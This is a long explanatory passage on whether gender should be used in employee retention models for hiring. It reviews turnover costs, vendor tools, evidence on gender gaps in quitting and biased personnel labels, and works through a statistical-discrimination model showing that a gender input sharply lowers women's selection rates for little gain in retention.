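# Gender as a predictor of employee retention in hiring models

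## How employers predict who will stay

A retention model uses statistics to estimate how long a person will stay in a job, or the chance that they will still be there after a set date. Employers run these models on current staff and job applicants, and may reject applicants whose estimates are low.

A retention model is built from the records of past employees. If one gender left sooner than the other in those records, gender helps predict who will leave, and so does anything correlated with gender. The model can then give an applicant a lower score because others of the same gender left early, even if that applicant would have stayed for years.

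### Why employers want the prediction

Estimates of what it costs to replace an employee vary widely. HR Dive, a trade news site, put the average cost of turnover at $45,236 in its coverage of expectations for 2026, up from $36,723 a year earlier, but didn't say whether that was per departure or per company per year. The figure comes from a Harris Poll survey for a staffing company, which has an interest in making turnover look expensive. A research review by Equitable Growth (2020) found that replacing someone who leaves for a better job costs an average of 40 percent of their annual salary. Recruiting alone costs much less. In a 2026 survey by SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, the median cost per hire was $1,300 for ordinary positions and $15,000 for executives. That includes advertising, agency fees and recruiters' pay, but not training or lost output.

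The most careful and least alarming estimate of what turnover costs comes from *How Costly Is Turnover?* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021), which used daily sales figures from small retail teams. It counted even the time colleagues spend on recruiting and the drop in morale after someone announces they are leaving. It found that 10 percent more turnover costs a shop about as much as a 0.6 percent pay rise. So predicting retention may bring only a modest gain in some of the jobs where turnover is highest, which matters for any argument that the gain excuses a harm.

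Turnover is also uneven. SHRM put voluntary turnover at 10 percent in 2026, the lowest in a decade. Yet 41 percent of British HR professionals surveyed by their professional body, CIPD (2024), said new recruits at least sometimes quit within twelve weeks.

Cost is one reason employers try to predict retention, but I suspect that convenience also explains a good deal of the appeal. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) observed that employers treat long tenure as a simple, countable sign of a good hire, and a short stay as a sign of a bad fit. Leaving dates are already in the payroll system, while good measures of performance are scarce. Only one in five organisations in the SHRM survey measured quality of hire at all, and retention was among the three measures they used most.

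### Where the prediction enters hiring

Hiring usually runs through sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening (cutting it down), interviewing and final selection. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) names tenure as a key prediction target in sourcing and screening. For sourcing, *Employee Turnover Prediction* (Liu and Ge, 2025) proposes predicting which people are about to leave other companies, so that recruiters approach only those likely to move.

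Employers can use the score in screening either as a cut-off or as a ranking. A cut-off rejects everyone below a set number. A ranking can also exclude people, because the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, as Fabris and colleagues note, and a recruiter with ten interview slots may never reach the bottom of the list. Rieke and Bogen found that hiring tools rarely make the decision to hire but often automate rejections.

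Cadient Talent's *How SmartTenure™ Predicts Who Will Stay So You Hire for Staying Power* describes a current product that flags applicants as "Likely to Stay" or "At Risk". The company advises managers to text and schedule the first group straight away, and to check the second for problems with commuting and availability. Head office sets the thresholds, and each branch sees a simple signal.

### Building a retention model

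Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, describe in unusual detail a working system run by a hiring platform in Mexico. The platform builds a separate model for each client, and the researchers studied three large clients: a consumer goods company that hires warehouse and delivery workers, a coffeehouse chain and a clothing retailer.

The platform first needs records of past employees that show both their traits when they were hired and whether they stayed. A new client therefore keeps hiring in its usual way for a while. The recruits answer 42 questions from a WhatsApp chatbot, on traits such as rule adherence and emotional control, and the personnel department notes who is still employed after 90 days. The three firms supplied 8,119 such records. The records leave out applicants the firms rejected, so nobody knows how those people would have done. Raghavan,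 Barocas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that any model built on a client's own staff has this gap.

Each person is then given a label, the recorded outcome, which here is a yes or no for whether they stayed employed beyond 90 days. The consumer goods company kept 35.8 percent of its recruits that long, the clothing retailer 41.2 percent and the coffeehouse chain 66.1 percent. Another employer might use twelve months, which would make someone who left in month four a failure rather than a success. The label also leaves out why people left, so a dismissal, a better offer and a childcare arrangement that fell through are all coded the same way.

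The Mexican models' only features, the inputs they predict from, are the 42 questionnaire answers and seven trait scores that summarise them. The platform has each applicant's gender, age and education but leaves them out of the models, and it has no work histories. Other vendors use a wider range of data. Cadient Talent lists past tenure, commute tolerance, references and how quickly an applicant completes each step, and Cangrade advertises a forecast from personality and motivation data.

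In training, software searches for a rule that links the features to the label. The rule estimates Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that a person stays (Y = 1) given a set of answers x. Alidaee and colleagues had no access to the platform's deployed models, so they built their own from the same data. They compared five methods, and the best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They then tested it on records kept out of the training. When one person who stayed and one who left were picked at random, the models scored the stayer higher between 85.5 and 91.4 percent of the time, depending on the firm, compared with 50 percent by chance. Prediction was good even at the firm where it was least accurate, though the model there still ranked about one pair in seven incorrectly.

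The models' accuracy did not carry over from one employer to another. When Alidaee and colleagues ran all three models on the same 172,242 later applications, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.07 to −0.11). Two models trained on separate halves of a single firm's records agreed better, but only moderately (0.38 to 0.45). A low score therefore means that the applicant's answers resemble those of people who left this employer, not that the applicant is generally unreliable. Training the model on a different sample of the employer's past workers would have changed the ranking considerably.

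The last step turns the score into a decision. Suppose an employer rejects everyone with less than a 0.60 chance of staying. The employer then rejects an applicant at 0.59 as well as one at 0.10, even though, if the probabilities are right, 59 of every 100 applicants at 0.59 would have stayed. Any threshold normally rejects some people who would have stayed, whether or not the data include gender, but including gender can change which people those are.

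### Yes-or-no models and survival analysis

The Mexican system is a classifier that sorts people into stayers and leavers at one date. This is easy to build and explain, but it wastes information. With a twelve-month label, for example, a person who joined four months ago and is still employed has no label yet.

Survival analysis, a family of methods for modelling the time until an event, can include an employee who had not left when observation ended at four months. It records their tenure as "at least four months", which statisticians call right-censored. *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding* (2025) applies survival analysis to resignations at one company, using the standard Kaplan–Meier method. The method calculates, at each departure, the share of people still under observation who did not leave, and multiplies these shares together.

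Suppose one of ten recruits leaves in month two, so the retention curve drops to 9/10. Two others joined only three months ago, so they are no longer counted after month three, and seven remain. One of the seven leaves in month five, and the curve falls to 9/10 × 6/7, or about 77 percent. Treating the two newcomers as stayers would have given 80 percent, and excluding them would have given 75 percent.

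A Cox model, another standard tool, relates a person's features to their risk of leaving at each moment. If long commuters had a hazard ratio of 1.5, those still in the job would be leaving at 1.5 times the rate of everyone else. In the resignation study, these ratios could change at six months and at three years of tenure. This matters for gender because two groups can leave at different rates in their first year and at nearly the same rate afterwards. Recording only whether someone had left by a single date would hide that pattern.

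### Gender, proxies and discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. An employer may reject a driver for lacking a licence, but generally not for being a woman. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. For example, a two-year gap in a CV is a proxy for gender if more women than men have one.

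A hiring model is gender-aware if the applicant's gender is one of its inputs, and gender-blind otherwise. A gender-blind model must give the same score to a man and a woman whose applications are otherwise identical, while a gender-aware model may score them differently. The Mexican models are gender-blind because gender is not an input, whether or not men and women tend to answer the 42 questions differently.

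Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging a person partly by the average of their group because information about the person is incomplete. The idea goes back to Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973, who showed that groups can fare unequally even when employers bear them no ill will. For example, a warehouse manager who has no dislike of working with women might reject a woman because women there have tended to leave sooner and her application form contains little other information. Rejecting her out of dislike would be prejudice, but she loses the job in both cases. Statistical discrimination can also reinforce itself, since people who expect employers to undervalue them have less reason to train or apply.

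A retention model predicts whether someone will stay based on the average for people with similar characteristics. If gender is an input, the model can reproduce the statistical discrimination Phelps and Arrow described, in which employers judge individuals by their group's average. The model's average comes from personnel records rather than a manager's hunch, so it is less likely to be a pure stereotype, though the records may reflect how the employer treated people.

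The law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when an employer takes ten points off every woman's retention score. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, an employer who rejects everyone with a career break, and so rejects far more women than men, discriminates indirectly if the rule has no bearing on the job.

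The usual first measurement is the impact ratio, the selection rate of the less selected group divided by that of the more selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass a cut-off, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. Under American guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

Data on gender usually come from a database field with two values. Laws mostly use the term "sex", personnel systems use "sex" or "gender" with little consistency, and researchers work with whatever was recorded. Alidaee and colleagues, for example, report the percentage of applicants who are female. Such figures leave out non-binary people or put them in the wrong category, and a transgender employee's record may not match their gender. Rieke and Bogen warn that sorting applicants into "male" and "female" can marginalise these groups even when the purpose is to check for equality. The evidence on retention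 therefore mostly compares people recorded as men with people recorded as women.

### Scoring applicants and scoring staff

Much of the research on turnover concerns current employees. SHRM describes "flight risk" software that combines signs such as absenteeism, time since the last promotion and activity on LinkedIn. The employer may then offer a promotion or discuss workload before someone resigns. If the software wrongly flags someone, the employer has helped an employee who would have stayed anyway.

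An employer that rejects an applicant with the same score never sees how long that person would have stayed, so no later record corrects the model if the prediction was wrong. Results from models of current staff also do not fully apply to applicants, because those models use absences and missed promotions, which applicants cannot have with an employer before they start work.

Fabris and colleagues point out that employers can also use turnover data about current staff to help decide dismissals. They cite a 2023 survey in which 98 percent of 300 American HR leaders said that software and algorithms would help with layoff decisions that year.

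### How common retention scores are

Cadient Talent, Cangrade and Arena Analytics sell retention scores. SHRM's *Retention Prediction* listing describes Arena's product as predicting whether a candidate will stay for a set period. Eightfold AI's *Retaining and growing talent through skills-based hiring* uses survival curves to argue that applicants with a high match score, a measure of fit with the job, stay longer.

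It is much less clear how many employers use retention scores, because surveys tend to ask about AI in hiring as a whole. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a 2026 survey by MyPerfectResume, which sells résumé help, reports that 73 percent of employers use AI in hiring decisions. Academic studies suggest lower use. *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) found only modest use among New Jersey employers, and more for non-managerial vacancies than for managerial ones. *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, also by Liu, Eaton and colleagues, surveyed 233 organisations in 2023 and found that 38 percent used no AI hiring tool. Among the rest, 38 percent used AI at least sometimes to score or rank applicants. That is roughly a quarter of all the organisations, and retention scores can account for only part of that use.

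Vendors disclose little that would show whether their scores treat men and women alike. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 assessment vendors in April 2019. Clients generally chose which outcome to predict, including how long employees stay, and most sites did not make clear whether or how the vendor had validated its models. Only seven vendors discussed adverse impact or legal compliance for their own assessments.

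Cadient Talent's current page gives more detail, but its claims are still hard to assess. The company promises to exclude sensitive attributes, remove proxies and monitor results by subgroup, but the page gives no results by sex. The listed inputs include past tenure and commuting, both obvious candidates for proxies for sex. The headline result is six-month retention of 96 percent, compared with 37.5 percent before. The 96 percent covers only hires flagged as likely to stay, while the 37.5 percent is the retailer's earlier retention, so the comparison cannot show how many applicants marked "At Risk" would also have stayed.

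Outsiders can rarely check vendors' claims that their hiring models are unbiased. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) is the first study of deployed hiring algorithms across several employers that share a vendor. It covers about 4.2 million applications handled by the assessment company pymetrics. The company tries to remove bias from every model it builds, but 10.6 percent of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. This finding concerns race, and hiring models in general, but it is a good reason to check vendors' claims about gender bias too.

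## Whether gender predicts retention, and why

Women leave their employers slightly sooner than men in some data, at about the same rate in other data, and later in a few cases. The retention gap (the difference between men's and women's average tendency to stay) varies with the decade, occupation, pay and time since hiring, so there is no standard figure that an employer could apply to its own applicants.

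### National figures

Recent US figures show a small difference in tenure between men and women. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in January 2026 the median man had been with his employer for 4.3 years and the median woman for 4.0. Two years earlier the medians were 4.2 and 3.6 years, so the difference halved. The US Employee Benefit Research Institute's *While Median Tenure During Past 40 Years for Workers Remains Around Five* (2025) shows a longer convergence among workers aged 25 and over, with men's median tenure falling over those decades and women's rising.

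Tenure is only a rough guide to who leaves, because it measures how long people have held jobs they are still in. A company that doubles the number of women on its staff this year will show short tenure among women even if none of them quits.

Rates of job changing measure retention more directly. In Australia, 7.1 percent of women and 7.4 percent of men changed jobs in the year to February 2026, according to Johnson's *Record-low number of Australians changing jobs as labour market slows*. A year earlier women had the higher rate, at 7.9 percent against 7.6, so an employer using these figures to predict which gender was more likely to stay would have reached opposite conclusions in the two years. The official release, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Job mobility continues to decline into 2026*, counts employed people who changed employer, so it misses anyone who stopped working altogether,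 which women have historically done more often than men.

Age and occupation make far more difference than sex. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Job mobility continues to decline into 2025* reports that around 12 percent of people aged 15 to 24 changed jobs, compared with 1 percent of those aged 65 and over. In the bureau's 2026 figures, 9.5 percent of machinery operators and drivers changed jobs, compared with 5.3 percent of managers. Tenure in the United States also varies by occupation. The Oregon Employment Department's *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years* gives national medians of 2.5 years for personal care and service workers and 2.8 years for health care support, both fields that employ many women. Occupation probably explains some of the difference between men and women.

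Canada has the clearest long-term data on quitting. Statistics Canada examined data on workers from 1983 to 2003, and the Progressive Economics Forum's *Gender and job quit rates* reproduces the results. In 1984, 7.0 percent of women and 5.5 percent of men quit their jobs. By 1994 the rates were 5.6 and 5.5 percent, and in 2002 they were 7.7 and 7.6 percent. Women took about four days of paid sick leave a year, compared with two for men, but age, wages and union status accounted for half of that difference.

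Statisticians usually express a gap between two groups in standard deviations, written d. If people's underlying tendency to stay follows a bell curve with the same spread among men and women, and those below a fixed point on the curve quit within the year, the Canadian gap was a d of about 0.12 in 1984 and less than 0.01 in 2002. With a d of 0.12, a randomly chosen man would have a stronger tendency to stay than a randomly chosen woman about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap.

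### Comparing people in similar jobs

A man and a woman who apply for the same vacancy would do the same work for roughly the same pay, so the employer needs to know whether women leave sooner than men in comparable jobs. Overall quit rates do not measure this.

Viscusi's *Sex Differences in Worker Quitting* (1980) found that women in a large American sample quit more often than men. Differences in their jobs and in regional economic conditions explained half of the actual gap and almost all of the gap that the statistical model predicted. If women had held the same kinds of jobs as men and been as likely to be past their first year, the model would have predicted that they quit less often than men.

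A decade later, Light and Ureta (1990), in *Gender Differences in the Quit Behavior of Young Workers*, asked whether an employer could tell in advance which women would stay. They applied a hazard model, from the same family as the Cox model, to American surveys that followed 4,600 young men from 1966 to 1981 and 4,490 young women from 1968 to 1985.

Light and Ureta concluded that, across the whole sample, women had a higher risk of leaving than men. They also estimated that 58 percent of the women and 46 percent of the men were "movers", people who tend to leave for reasons the survey did not capture. An employer would therefore have had more trouble identifying the women who would stay than the men who would.

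Separating people by year of birth and comparing them at the same ages, 24 to 31, changed the result. Among women born between 1944 and 1946, 61 percent were movers, whose risk of leaving was 4.9 times that of the others. Among women born between 1952 and 1954, these hidden reasons no longer mattered. Apart from a new baby, the important predictors were things an employer could see at hiring, such as schooling and work history.

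Light and Ureta then analyzed men and women together, using only what an employer would know at the time of hiring. For people born between 1944 and 1946, being a woman made no difference to the risk of leaving, so an employer had no reason to mark women down. For people born between 1950 and 1952, women's risk was 17 percent lower than men's, so marking women down would have favored the applicants more likely to leave.

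The gap also changes with tenure. Sicherman (1993), in *Gender Differences in Departure from a Large Firm*, found that women at one company were more likely than men to leave early on, but after five years were less likely to leave than men with similar characteristics. Viscusi found that men and women quit at roughly the same rate after the first year of work. A model that predicts who will stay 90 days could therefore penalise women at a company where one that predicts who will stay ten years would favour them.

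Royalty (1998), in *Job‐to‐Job and Job‐to‐Nonemployment Turnover by Gender and Education Level*, traced the gender difference in turnover to less educated women. A hiring model that penalized all women would therefore also penalize female graduates, whose turnover doesn't justify it.

Two broader studies suggest that the gap is now small. A meta-analysis by Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner (2000) found that women quit at about the same rate as men. In *The gender gap in voluntary turnover*, Artz (2023) used two American datasets and controlled for people's jobs and personal characteristics. He found that the gap in quitting had declined over time, and that the effect of parenthood on quitting had become more similar for men and women.

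### Where women still leave sooner

Some employers would still find a gap between women's and men's quit rates in their own records. Peter Hom, a co-author of the meta-analysis that found almost no difference, later found one in data on about half a million professionals and managers at large American companies. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Women and minorities' high quit rates make corporate diversity difficult* (2007) reports his predicted quit rates of 4.61 percent for women and 3.46 percent for men. The gap remained after he controlled for tenure and other influences. *Challenging conventional wisdom about employee turnover*, an academic paper on 20 of these corporations, put women's turnover at 1.53 times men's, though the difference varied by seniority and occupation.

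This evidence deserves weight because retention models are trained on corporate personnel files. But when quit rates are low, even a large ratio between them can mean a difference of only a few people. At Hom's rates, about 46 of every 1,000 women would quit, compared with 35 of every 1,000 men. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, d is about 0.13, close to the Canadian figure for 1984.

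The difference persists near the top of large companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Falling Down Hard* (2025) describes a study of executives at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad American stock index, from 2001 to 2021. Women just below chief executive were 15 to 20 percent more likely than men with similar profiles to leave their roles in a given year.

People can leave an employer without leaving their career. *Gender Disparity in STEM Disciplines* (Xu, 2008) compared male and female science and engineering faculty at American research universities. Men and women were equally likely to intend to leave academia, but women were more likely to intend to move to another post within it. This gives a university some reason to look for problems with the posts women want to leave.

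### Causes that look the same in the records

Light and Ureta used surveys that recorded why people had left their last job, which a yes-or-no retention label does not show. The reasons differed sharply by sex.

| Reason for leaving | Men (%) | Women (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fired | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Laid off | 26.1 | 22.6 |
| Quit for health or family reasons | 4.3 | 23.7 |
| Quit because dissatisfied with the job | 29.9 | 26.8 |
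| Quit for a better job | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Quit for school | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Quit for another reason | 8.9 | 12.9 |

The surveys recorded a reason for leaving in only about 27 percent of jobs, and these jobs date from the 1960s to the 1980s, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the present. They do show that men had their own common reason for leaving, which was to take a better job, and this left employers with a vacancy just as a woman's leaving to look after a baby did.

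The health and family row looks like the strongest case for treating gender itself as the cause. In Light and Ureta's full sample, having a child aged one or under raised a woman's risk of leaving by about 46 percent, while the birth of a child lowered a man's by about 28 percent. Among women born in the 1940s, the higher risk continued while they had a child under school age, but among those born in the 1950s it lasted only about a year.

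Employers also influence whether a birth leads to a resignation. Light and Ureta suggest that some mothers change jobs to get shorter hours or a fixed schedule, which their existing employer could perhaps have offered. Family ties can also keep people in a job. *One Hundred Years of Employee Turnover Theory and Research* (Hom, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes employees who stay so that their families keep their health benefits or their children keep a good school.

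In personnel records, an effect of pay on leaving can also look like an effect of gender. At their first interview, the women in Light and Ureta's sample earned 77 percent as much per hour as the men. Their estimates imply that a 10 percent higher wage was associated with a risk of leaving that was about 5 percent lower for women and 2 percent lower for men. Viscusi found that extra pay affected men's and women's quitting almost equally. On either result, an employer that pays women less should expect more of them to leave. *Gender Differences in Departures from a Large Firm* (1996), the published version of Sicherman's study, reports that women who switched jobs were much more likely than men to give higher wages, rather than better opportunities, as the reason.

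Harassment also causes people to leave. *Sexual Harassment and Gender Inequality in the Labor Market* (Olle Folke and Johanna Rickne, 2022) combined a Swedish survey with official employment registers. Both women and men reported more harassment in workplaces dominated by the other sex. Women who reported harassment were more likely to move to a new workplace, typically one with more women and lower pay. A personnel database would usually record such a move as an ordinary resignation.

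Being outnumbered may itself affect whether people quit. The economist Illoong Kwon studied how quit rates changed after company mergers altered the mix of men and women that employees worked with. Employees preferred colleagues of their own gender, most strongly when their gender was in the minority. Men, for instance, became less likely to quit when a merger gave them more male managers. So a woman's chance of staying can depend partly on how many other women the employer has hired, and a model that rejects women can make the women who work there more likely to quit.

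These causes are hard to separate, even with data as detailed as Uber's. A 2018 study by current and former Uber employees found that women drivers earned 7 percent less per active hour than men, although the company's algorithm did not use gender to allocate trips. The researchers attributed the whole gap to where and how fast people drove and how much experience they had. Women had less experience because they left the platform more often and drove fewer hours in the weeks they worked.

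*A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of a machine learning textbook, asks why so many women stopped driving for Uber, and notes that the 7 percent pay gap is small beside the 2.7-fold gap in participation. The Uber researchers had checked whether riders cancelled on women, but not whether riders harassed them until they gave up driving. The chapter doesn't show that harassment was the cause. Low earnings are another possible cause, since drivers with less experience earned less, and women who earned less had more reason to leave before gaining experience. Whichever explanation is right, a retention model trained on Uber's records would predict that women leave sooner.

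### When the label records the employer's conduct

There is some direct evidence that better conditions make people stay. Hom and colleagues describe research by the psychologist Charles Hulin on a company that set out in 1964 to make its employees more satisfied. Satisfaction rose, and turnover fell in 1966. Other early studies they review found that people who left rated their leaders, pay and working conditions worse than people who stayed did.

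A retention label therefore partly reflects how the employer treated someone. Suppose a delivery company hires 100 men and 100 women at each of two depots. At the northern depot, 70 of the men and 70 of the women stay for a year. At the southern depot, where a supervisor harasses women, 70 of the men stay but only 40 of the women. Across both depots, 70 percent of the men and 55 percent of the women stay.

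A model that includes gender but not the depot will learn that women are 15 points less likely to stay. It will then mark down women who apply to the northern depot, where they stay exactly as long as men. Adding the depot to the model would correct that mistake, but women who apply to the southern depot would still get low scores because of what the supervisor did. Even if the company dismisses the supervisor, the old labels stay in the training data.

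Employers can also cause the turnover they expect. Light and Ureta note that employers often withhold training and promotion from people they expect to quit. Light and Ureta also found signs that workers settle into a job as they build skills specific to it. A manager who overestimates how often women quit and underestimates how often men do may therefore refuse to train a woman, which gives her less reason to stay. If she leaves, her leaving will seem to confirm the manager's belief.

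A model trained on accurate records would not learn the manager's misconception, but it could not correct for turnover that the misconception had caused.

### Faults in the labels

Even at an employer that treats everyone alike, the labels can misstate who would stay, partly because many of them count dismissals as leaving. Firings and layoffs ended 29 percent of the men's jobs and 25 percent of the women's in the table above. A pioneering 1955 study of job satisfaction and turnover made the same mistake by mixing involuntary terminations with quits, as Hom and colleagues note. If a manager dismisses women for errors that he forgives in men, a model trained on the results will predict that women are less likely to stay.

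Counting parental leave as quitting can make women seem much more likely than men to leave an employer. Statistics Canada did not count people as having quit if they returned to their employer in the same year or the next. In 2002, 4.2 percent of Canadian women took temporary leave for pregnancy or maternity. A payroll system that recorded those women as having left would have shown departure rates of roughly 12 percent for women and 7.6 percent for men, although their quit rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

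The records also cover only people the employer hired, and the way it chose them can distort the comparison. Suppose 60 percent of male applicants and 60 percent of female applicants would stay for a year. A manager who doubts women's commitment hires men regardless of their references, but hires only women with outstanding references, 75 percent of whom would stay. The records will show a higher retention rate for women, even though male and female applicants were equally likely to stay. If the manager instead hires women only for the Christmas rush, the records will show them leaving sooner. If an employer has hired only ten women, one departure changes their retention rate by ten percentage points.

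Finally, the records describe people hired in the past. A yes-or-no model of who stays for three years has to learn from people who joined at least three years ago, and an employer with few recruits may have to go back much further to find enough. The women in Light and Ureta's two cohorts were born only about eight years apart. Among the older women, schooling made no clear difference to how soon they left. Among the younger women, those with at least 16 years of schooling had a risk of leaving about a third lower than those who had not finished high school. A model trained on the older women would have given little or no weight to a degree when scoring the younger ones.

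## How a gender field changes scores and shortlists

Even in the large American companies where women quit sooner than men, the retention gap was small (d of about 0.13). But a small gap can greatly change who gets hired when a model has gender as an input. In the example below, men are only slightly more likely to stay, yet the model picks more than twice as many men as women, and the employer gains almost nothing.

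### The prediction formula

The standard account of how this happens comes from Phelps's 1972 paper on productivity and pay. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) presents it as a signal extraction problem, in which an employer tries to estimate a quantity it can't see from a noisy measurement. The same mathematics applies if that quantity is a person's tendency to stay.

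Call an applicant's true tendency to stay y. Within each gender, y follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of μ, which may differ between women and men. The employer sees only a signal s, such as a questionnaire score, which equals y plus random error. Signal reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in s that comes from y and not from the error. The best prediction, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is

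ŷ = (1 − ρ)μ + ρs

This is a weighted average of what the employer knows about the group and what it knows about the person. The group average counts for more when the evidence about the person is weaker. It drops out if the signal is perfect (ρ = 1), and everyone gets their group's average if the signal is pure noise (ρ = 0).

Suppose ρ is 0.2, the women's average is 0 and the men's is 0.2, so d is 0.2 in men's favour. A woman and a man both have a signal of 3.0. Her predicted tendency to stay is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.60, and his is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.76. She would need a signal of 3.8 to match him.

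A model can learn this penalty from data without anyone programming it. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, noted that employers could estimate the formula by ordinary regression because they can evaluate workers after hiring them. A retention model does much the same with records of who stayed. With enough records containing the signal and a gender field, a regression would produce a weight of 0.2 on the signal and a bonus of 0.16 for being a man.

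A ρ of 0.2 seems realistic for some turnover models but low for others. If half of a group would stay, a signal with a reliability of ρ = 0.2 scores a stayer above a leaver about 70 percent of the time, close to the 70.4 percent that Liu and Ge report for their turnover model. The models that Alidaee and colleagues built did much better, and matching them in this set-up would require a ρ above 0.5.

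### Hiring one applicant in ten

Suppose 5,000 women and 5,000 men apply, with d and ρ both still at 0.2, and the employer hires the top 1,000. The table compares ranking them by the gender-aware prediction with ranking them by the signal alone. It also shows the result if the employer knew each person's true tendency to stay.

| Ranking | Women hired | Men hired | Impact ratio | Hires' average tendency to stay |
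|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender-aware prediction | 6.2% | 13.8% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Signal alone | 9.2% | 10.8% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Perfect knowledge | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.70 | 1.86 |

The last column is in standard deviations above the women's average.

In the first row, the predictions within each gender follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of √ρ, or about 0.45. To hire exactly 1,000 people, the employer has to set the cut-off at a prediction of 0.69. This is 1.54 standard deviations above the average prediction for women and 1.09 above the average for men, so 6.2 percent of women and 13.8 percent of men score above it.

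The man and the woman both have a signal of 3.0, but his score of 0.76 clears this cut-off and her score of 0.60 does not. If the employer ranked by the signal alone, it would hire both, because the cut-off would be a signal of 2.97.

The gender-aware model's predictions here are right on average for both women and men. But hiring by those predictions produces a much larger disparity (0.45) than hiring the people who really have the strongest tendency to stay (0.70).

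Ranking by the signal alone understates a real gender difference and so errs in the other direction, but by less. It hires 461 women, 48 more than the 413 hired under perfect knowledge. The gender-aware model hires 311, which is 102 fewer than under perfect knowledge.

### Why accurate predictions exaggerate the gap

People's true tendency to stay has a standard deviation of 1 within each gender. A gap of 0.2 between the averages is small by comparison, so many women are more likely to stay than most men.

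An employer with weak evidence can't identify exceptional people, so the formula pulls each prediction towards the average for that person's gender. With ρ at 0.2, the standard deviation of predictions within each gender shrinks from 1 to 0.45. The gap between the two averages stays the same, because the errors in individual signals cancel out over a large group. A gap of 0.2 is therefore now 0.45 of a standard deviation, and few women's predictions reach the top of the list.

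In general, the gap measured against the spread is d/√ρ for gender-aware predictions, d for people's true tendencies and d√ρ for the raw signal. As ρ approaches zero, each person's prediction approaches the average for their gender. An employer with a useless questionnaire and a gender field would therefore rank every man above every woman and hire only men, however small the true gap.

The cut-off causes the exaggeration. Aigner and Cain's model of pay has no cut-off, and each worker earns exactly what the employer predicts they will produce. The average difference in pay between two groups then equals the average difference in productivity, because overpayments and underpayments cancel out within each group. Aigner and Cain therefore did not count the result as economic discrimination. They argued that equal pay for equal test scores would itself discriminate against the group with the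 higher average.

That argument is much weaker for hiring, where an applicant either gets the job or doesn't. A woman can be rejected because her prediction is slightly too low, and nothing that happens to other women makes up for that.

Aigner and Cain also conceded that, at every level of true ability, members of the group with the lower average get less than equally able members of the other group. For example, an employer with perfect knowledge would hire both a woman and a man who are 1.5 standard deviations above the women's average. Under the gender-aware ranking, she has a 17 percent chance of getting the job and he has a 28 percent chance. Under a ranking based on the signal alone, each has a 23 percent chance.

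### What the employer gains

If people were hired at random, their average tendency to stay would be 0.10 standard deviations above the women's average. Hiring on the signal alone raises this by about 0.79, to 0.892, and adding gender raises it by another 0.012, to 0.904.

Suppose anyone whose true tendency to stay is above the women's average will stay for a year, so that 50 percent of female applicants and 58 percent of male applicants would stay. When the employer adds gender to the model, it hires 150 men in place of 150 women. About 118 of those men will stay, compared with about 114 of the women they replaced, so retention among the 1,000 hires rises from roughly 83.5 to 83.9 percent.

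The gain is small because the applicants whose outcome changes are all near the cut-off, so the women who lose their places and the men who replace them have similar chances of staying. The swaps still change the gender balance of the intake a great deal.

A slightly better questionnaire, with ρ raised from 0.200 to about 0.206, would give the employer the same average tendency to stay if it ranked candidates by the signal alone. The impact ratio would still be around 0.85.

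Employers partly determine the quality of the signal, though economists long left this out of their models. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, notes that Phelps's theory can be read cynically to mean that unequal results are unfortunate but efficient, because the information is fixed. Newer models undercut that reading by letting employers choose how to learn about workers. In one of them, by Bartoš and colleagues (2016), employers can learn as much as they like about a worker, but greater precision takes more attention, and their choices may amplify existing differences between groups.

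The gain also depends on the gap being real. Suppose the company's records count parental leave as quitting and show a gap of 0.2, but male and female applicants are equally likely to stay. A model using that figure would hire 6.9 percent of the women and 13.1 percent of the men. The average tendency to stay among its hires would be about 0.012 lower than if the employer had ignored gender, a loss as large as the gain from a correct figure of 0.2.

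### How far the result depends on the numbers

Most of the evidence on quitting shows gaps smaller than a d of 0.2, and ρ varies between employers, so the next table varies both d and ρ while keeping the one-in-ten selection. The third column gives the share of stayer–leaver pairs that the signal ranks correctly, assuming half of the group would stay.

| d | ρ | Pairs ranked correctly | Impact ratio, gender-aware | Impact ratio, signal alone | Impact ratio, perfect knowledge | Gain from adding gender |
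|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 64% | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 83% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 64% | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 70% | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 83% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.003 |

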